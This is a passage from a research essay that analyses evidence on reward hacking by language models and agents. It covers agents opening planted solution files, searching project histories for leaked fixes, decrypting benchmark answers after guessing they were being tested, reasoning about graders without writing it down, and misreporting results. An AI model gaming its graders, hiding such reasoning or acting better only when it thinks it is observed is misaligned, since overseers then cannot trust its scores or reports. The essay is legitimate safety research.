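| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 48% |

The smallest model developed little knowledge of the tests and rarely cheated, so the threshold for cheating seems to lie between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. It probably applies only to flaws like these, which take some knowledge of how test programs work to exploit. Lyu and colleagues' model also had 1.5 billion parameters, yet it learned to answer with a lone brace after seeing a few examples.

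A model can understand the grader well and still have a low exploit rate. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score in this comparison but cheated no more than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version of Llama without instruction training scored 0.65 and cheated about as often as the Instruct version. Instruction training apparently improved the model's understanding of the tests without making it cheat more. Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety behaviour restrained the Instruct version.

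Rewarding honest work didn't remove that knowledge either. At about step 180 of the main run, when the model was cheating 40% of the time, the researchers began rewarding it with the proper tests. Within 20 steps, its cheating fell to 6%, but its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought the flawed tests back 80 steps after the switch, frequent cheating returned in only 22 steps. By contrast, random rewards reduced the PRIME score to roughly the level of an honest model.

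In other branches of the run, the researchers fixed two of the three flaws and left one open. The model soon concentrated on the remaining flaw, and its answers about that flaw improved 12 to 17 steps before it began exploiting the flaw more. A fixed habit would not have adapted this way. Because the model already used all three exploits, selection alone could have shifted it towards whichever one still worked, but that would not explain why its answers improved first.

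### Thoughts about the grader that stay unwritten

All these models wrote a chain of thought, so their results can't show whether they could have learned as much about their graders without one. But some evidence suggests that a trained model can use such knowledge without writing it down.

When Beigi and colleagues asked the model directly about cheating solutions, about a third of the mechanism knowledge it revealed was missing from its chain of thought. The questions may have inflated this figure, because asking a model for a loophole can prompt it to think of one for the first time. An intervention on the network is more convincing. The researchers identified patterns of internal activity linked to the three kinds of knowledge and suppressed them, which lowered the cheating rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected ordinary coding accuracy. The suppression also reduced the number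 of solutions that passed the flawed tests but only some of the proper ones, so the patterns are not specific to cheating.

Højmark and colleagues designed tests to bring out reward-seeking. In these tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at one in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a checkpoint took such an action without writing any reasoning about the grader.

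Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes both kinds of grader modelling. Early in training, the model sometimes speculated in writing about a grader that nobody had mentioned. When asked to schedule a social-media post, it listed what a grader would probably check, such as the discount code and the absence of hashtags. Anthropic saw no clear cases of this in the finished model.

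Anthropic also looked for thoughts that the model didn't write down. It sampled tens of thousands of training attempts, translated some of the model's internal activity into short descriptions and had another model assess them. In about 5% of attempts, the activity suggested the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. The model seemed to be trying to game the grader in about 0.5% of all attempts, including those where the prompt mentioned grading. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

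Anthropic tested whether such representations affect the score in a later model, Claude Fable 5. According to Højmark and colleagues, suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The representation therefore seems to have helped the model score higher, in which case training would tend to strengthen it.

Premise 4 is probably right that knowledge of the grader makes more exploits reachable, but it overstates the role of written reasoning. A model that has trained on thousands of similar scoring scripts might recognise at once that only the closing signal counts. It would then need fewer steps to find the early exit, and could find it in a single forward pass. Written reasoning should help most when the model can't recognise the grader, such as when the grader's rule is in code that the model has to decode.

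If a model can reason about its grader without writing it down, the disappearance of that reasoning from the chain of thought is hard to interpret. In the test where o3 could falsify its readings, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether later training taught the model to behave well for better reasons or only to stop writing about oversight. In its earlier work, penalising stated intentions to cheat had only taught models to stop stating them. Later training also doesn't always remove the text, since metagaming in the programming task with no solution fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

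## What long agent runs show about the search for exploits

An agent can look for an exploit by acting as well as by thinking, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Records of these runs let readers follow the search, but they show much more about what the agent did than why.

### Ten games of Wordle

Researchers usually decide whether an agent cheated by reading its transcripts or having another model read them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided this by planting the exploits themselves. They put simple text games inside a simulated file system. In some games, a file contains the solution, and the software logs every attempt to open it. In others, the agent can read the game's source code, which has a deliberate bug. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one.

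In one experiment, agents played ten consecutive games of Wordle, in which a player guesses a five-letter word from coloured feedback. The agents kept the full record of earlier games in their context. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the ten-game series 20 times. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before first opening the solution file. They nearly always opened it again in later games. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never opened it.

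The agents found this exploit during a run, and the models' weights did not change between games. An agent that opened the file in the fourth game could still see its location in the fifth, but in a new run with an empty context, it would have only its original chance of finding the file. Training changes the weights, so an exploit selected during training can carry over to every later run.

Roth and colleagues call the hacking "addictive" and treat the repetition as a sign of intent. But an agent that remembers where the answer is no longer has to search for it, so the same pattern would appear even if its willingness to cheat stayed constant. In the earlier product F × U, the first success raises the chance of finding the exploit (F) to about 1, while the chance of using it (U) may stay the same. The slow start is harder to interpret, because the agents may have needed time to explore or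 may have become more willing to cheat after losing a few games.

When the researchers hid the file better, agents cheated less. The difficulty ranged from telling the agent where the file was to encrypting it, surrounding it with decoys and putting the key in another folder. This suggests that the difficulty of finding an exploit limits how often agents use it, although an encrypted file also looks more like something they shouldn't open. When the researchers made the games harder instead, for example by allowing fewer guesses, most models cheated more. A harder game doesn't make the file any easier to find, so it must have made the agents search more or become more willing to cheat.

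On the full benchmark of 21 games, 12 models exploited the bugs in an average of 34.8% of runs and opened the solution file in 12.7%. Accidental triggers may explain why bug exploits were more common, even though they should take more steps than reading an answer. In Minesweeper, for example, choosing a square that is already open reveals where the mines are. Gemma 4 31B, which had the lowest win rate without cheating, exploited bugs in 36% of runs, the same rate as Claude Sonnet 4.6. During training, accidents like these could provide the first rewarded exploits for selection to reinforce.

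An agent can also learn of an exploit from another agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with no submissions to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

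Of these agents, 33% found the exploit without help, cheating in the first round before there was anything to copy. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled as accepted, while a smaller majority copied one labeled as rejected. The label doesn't change how the cheat works, so it must affect agents' willingness to use it. Willingness may also explain the Wordle runs, where one unpunished look at the solution could have made the next seem more acceptable.

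### Looking for answers that aren't there

In 2025, METR gave o3 a task about programming contests. The model often wrote code to read the answers from files that didn't exist, wrongly assuming it had access to them. METR counted this as cheating because o3 seemed to have picked up the behaviour in training.

o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's broad set of software tasks, but on one research-engineering task it eventually cheated in every run. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on a task where METR tried this. METR knew of only one case of comparable cheating by human testers, even though they earned more for higher scores.

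Gui studied this kind of search more systematically in November 2026, using 20 repair tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux operating system. Gui blocked internet access, removed all later changes from the projects' histories and made the files read-only, so the agents could not find a finished fix. Eight models from five Chinese developers attempted each task three times.

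Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway. An agent typically began by working honestly and started searching when it got stuck. It first checked the project's history for later changes. If that failed, it might examine the underlying storage for deleted versions, then search the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the software or for hidden tests. Gui didn't count routine browsing of the history or remembering a fix from training as cheating.

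These searches were most common on the hardest problems. No model attempted one on two simple tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a standard label for an image format. However, Gui judged difficulty by how much scores varied between attempts. A task that every attempt fails would show little variation, so the result applies mainly to tasks at the edge of what models can do. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to trigger cheating, so the study can't show how often models cheat in ordinary work.

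### A learned shortcut or a deliberate search

Gui argues that the models learned a shortcut from training environments that leaked the answer, and that their behaviour is "not a sign of intelligence". Several observations fit this view. Different models used similar sequences of commands. They searched even where there was nothing to find, as they would if they had picked up the habit from leaky training tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately on the same tasks, showed practically none of this behaviour, so a capable model doesn't have to respond to a hard problem this way.

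But the commands may also be similar because a software project has a limited number of places where a later fix could be, and any sensible search would start with the easiest ones. Two of the runs also look more like deliberate searches than reflexes.

In one long run, a DeepSeek model had to fix a fault in Linux's networking code. It reasoned that the makers of such tests often copy a whole project and then reset it to an earlier date, so the fix might still be in the copy. It searched the project's history and then the storage beneath it, then checked whether it could reach the internet, and then whether the machine held another copy of the source code. Each failure led to a new guess about where the fix might be. When it ran out of places to look, it wrote its own plan.

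In the other, a GLM model remembered that the project's developers had once fixed the same fault. It tried to download the current code and got nothing. It then checked again whether the connection had failed, looked for leftover copies, and finally worked out a fix by analysing the code.

A fixed sequence of commands would not explain how these agents responded to each result. But training may have taught them to look for an existing answer when they get stuck, and left them to work out where to look. It is fair to call the habit of looking "not a sign of intelligence", but that phrase is a poor description of working out where to look. Leaks in a small share of the training tasks might have been enough to teach the habit, since it took only a few cheating examples to change the models trained on number puzzles.

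Even a deliberate search like this may not need much written reasoning, because after each failure the agent only has to think of one more place to look for a copy. An agent with its chain of thought switched off might search in much the same way, as GPT-5.6-sol seems to have done.

Gui did not have access to the models' training data or earlier versions, so the study doesn't test the claim about where the behaviour came from. Researchers could test it by storing a project's history in an unfamiliar system with its own commands. An agent with only a fixed habit would try the usual commands and stop, while one that was searching would learn the new ones. Running versions of a model saved before and after its training on coding tasks would show whether that training created the tendency to look.

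### How Claude identified the test it was taking

An example from early 2026 involves a much longer chain of steps. BrowseComp is an OpenAI test in which a model must find obscure information on the web. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the test's 1,266 problems with several agents working together. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of the company's investigation, reports 11 cases in which the answer came from material about the test. Most were ordinary leaks, where the agent came across the answer in a research paper or blog post.

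In two cases, the agent worked out where to find the answers. According to The Decoder, it began with a normal search, then noticed the question's unusual structure and suspected that it was being tested. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model had "independently hypothesized that it was being evaluated". The agent identified the test as BrowseComp and found the test's public code, which contained the encryption method and the key for the answers. Its web tool couldn't handle the encrypted file's format, so it found another copy and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

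flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* objects that the model didn't break any encryption, because the key was public. That is correct, but the decryption was never the hard part. The agent first had to guess that the question came from a test and work out which one. This is close to premise 4 of the argument from reasoning, in which a model finds an exploit by working out how it is being scored. None of the intermediate steps brought the agent any closer to an honest answer, so partial credit can't easily explain how it got there.

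The agent spent about 30 million tokens on legitimate research before it suspected it was being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that one run used about 40.5 million tokens in total, 38 times the median. Unintended solutions of all kinds appeared on 0.87% of problems with several agents and 0.24% with one. I would expect more searching to find more leaks, but the difference is only about 11 cases to three.

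Two successes in 1,266 problems is about one in 630. At that rate, a training run of 76,800 attempts on similar problems would contain about 120 successes, enough for training to reinforce. But the median attempt used about a million tokens, so such a run would need tens of billions of tokens. An agent that reasons and searches at length therefore seems able to find an exploit this long, if its developers can run enough attempts. Anthropic's results don't show whether an agent without a chain of thought could find it too.

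When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and ran the 11 problems again, the agents still solved eight. In most cases, then, the agents had used the exploit instead of doing honest work they were capable of.

### What transcripts can't show about cause

A transcript can show that an agent reasoned about an exploit, but not that it needed the reasoning to find it, because there is no matching run without reasoning for comparison.

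In the BrowseComp case, the agent may have identified the test only because it wrote down its suspicion and followed it up. It may instead have recognised the style of the question immediately, in which case its written reasoning only recorded this. The transcript would be the same either way. Roth and colleagues quote reasoning in which agents acknowledge the rules before breaking them, but this doesn't show how the agents found the exploits either.

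A transcript also cannot show whether an agent that searches the project history as soon as it gets stuck has just thought of doing so or is repeating a habit from training.

Researchers could learn more by restarting a recorded run partway through. They might take the BrowseComp run up to just before the agent first suspected a test, continue it 100 times with a chain of thought and 100 times without, and compare how often each group found the answers. The text before the restart would still contain earlier reasoning, so they would also have to restart from other points, including the beginning. Much shorter runs would make this practical. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds planted exploits to realistic coding and command-line tasks. Software can detect each one automatically, so nobody would have to read all the transcripts.

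### Low cheating rates in December 2026

Some of the strongest reasoning models now cheat very little on standard tests. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

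The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Faisal's article and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
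| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures show that better reasoners don't always cheat more, as the low rates of some Claude models on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* already suggested. They are much weaker evidence about whether reasoning helps a model find exploits, because a model with a low rate may find exploits and decline to use them. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was using. That shortcut takes hardly any search to find, so differences between models on such tasks probably come mostly from their willingness to take shortcuts. The high rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash therefore doesn't show that it is especially good at finding exploits.

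Instructions also affect how willing models are to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Stricter instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the system that ran the test, so some agents had apparently just looked for a different way to cheat.

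*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) shows how much a model's willingness to take a shortcut can depend on what it believes about its situation. peralice added one line to a task with a planted shortcut, identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, since they came from a few days' work and this comparison used a single task.

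If the extra line didn't affect how easily Fable 5.2 could find the shortcut, the model must have been able to find it in at least 34% of runs. Since it cheated in only 7%, it would have passed up the shortcut in about four-fifths or more of the runs where it found it. The low rate would then reflect restraint rather than a failure to find the exploit. But the line might also have made the model look less hard for shortcuts, and the cheating rate alone isn't enough to rule this out.

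If models behave better when they think they are being tested, low rates of bad behaviour on tests may overstate how well they behave elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity to link awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse.

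A low cheating rate can also mean that a test missed some cheating. On an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In some of the cheating runs, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first blamed grading errors, but a closer look showed that the model had misstated the numbers its own code used. It also exploited flaws in a separate programming task, partly by doing much of the work outside the measured section. Better reasoning is likely to help a model most with subtle exploits like these, which are harder for researchers to count than planted shortcuts.
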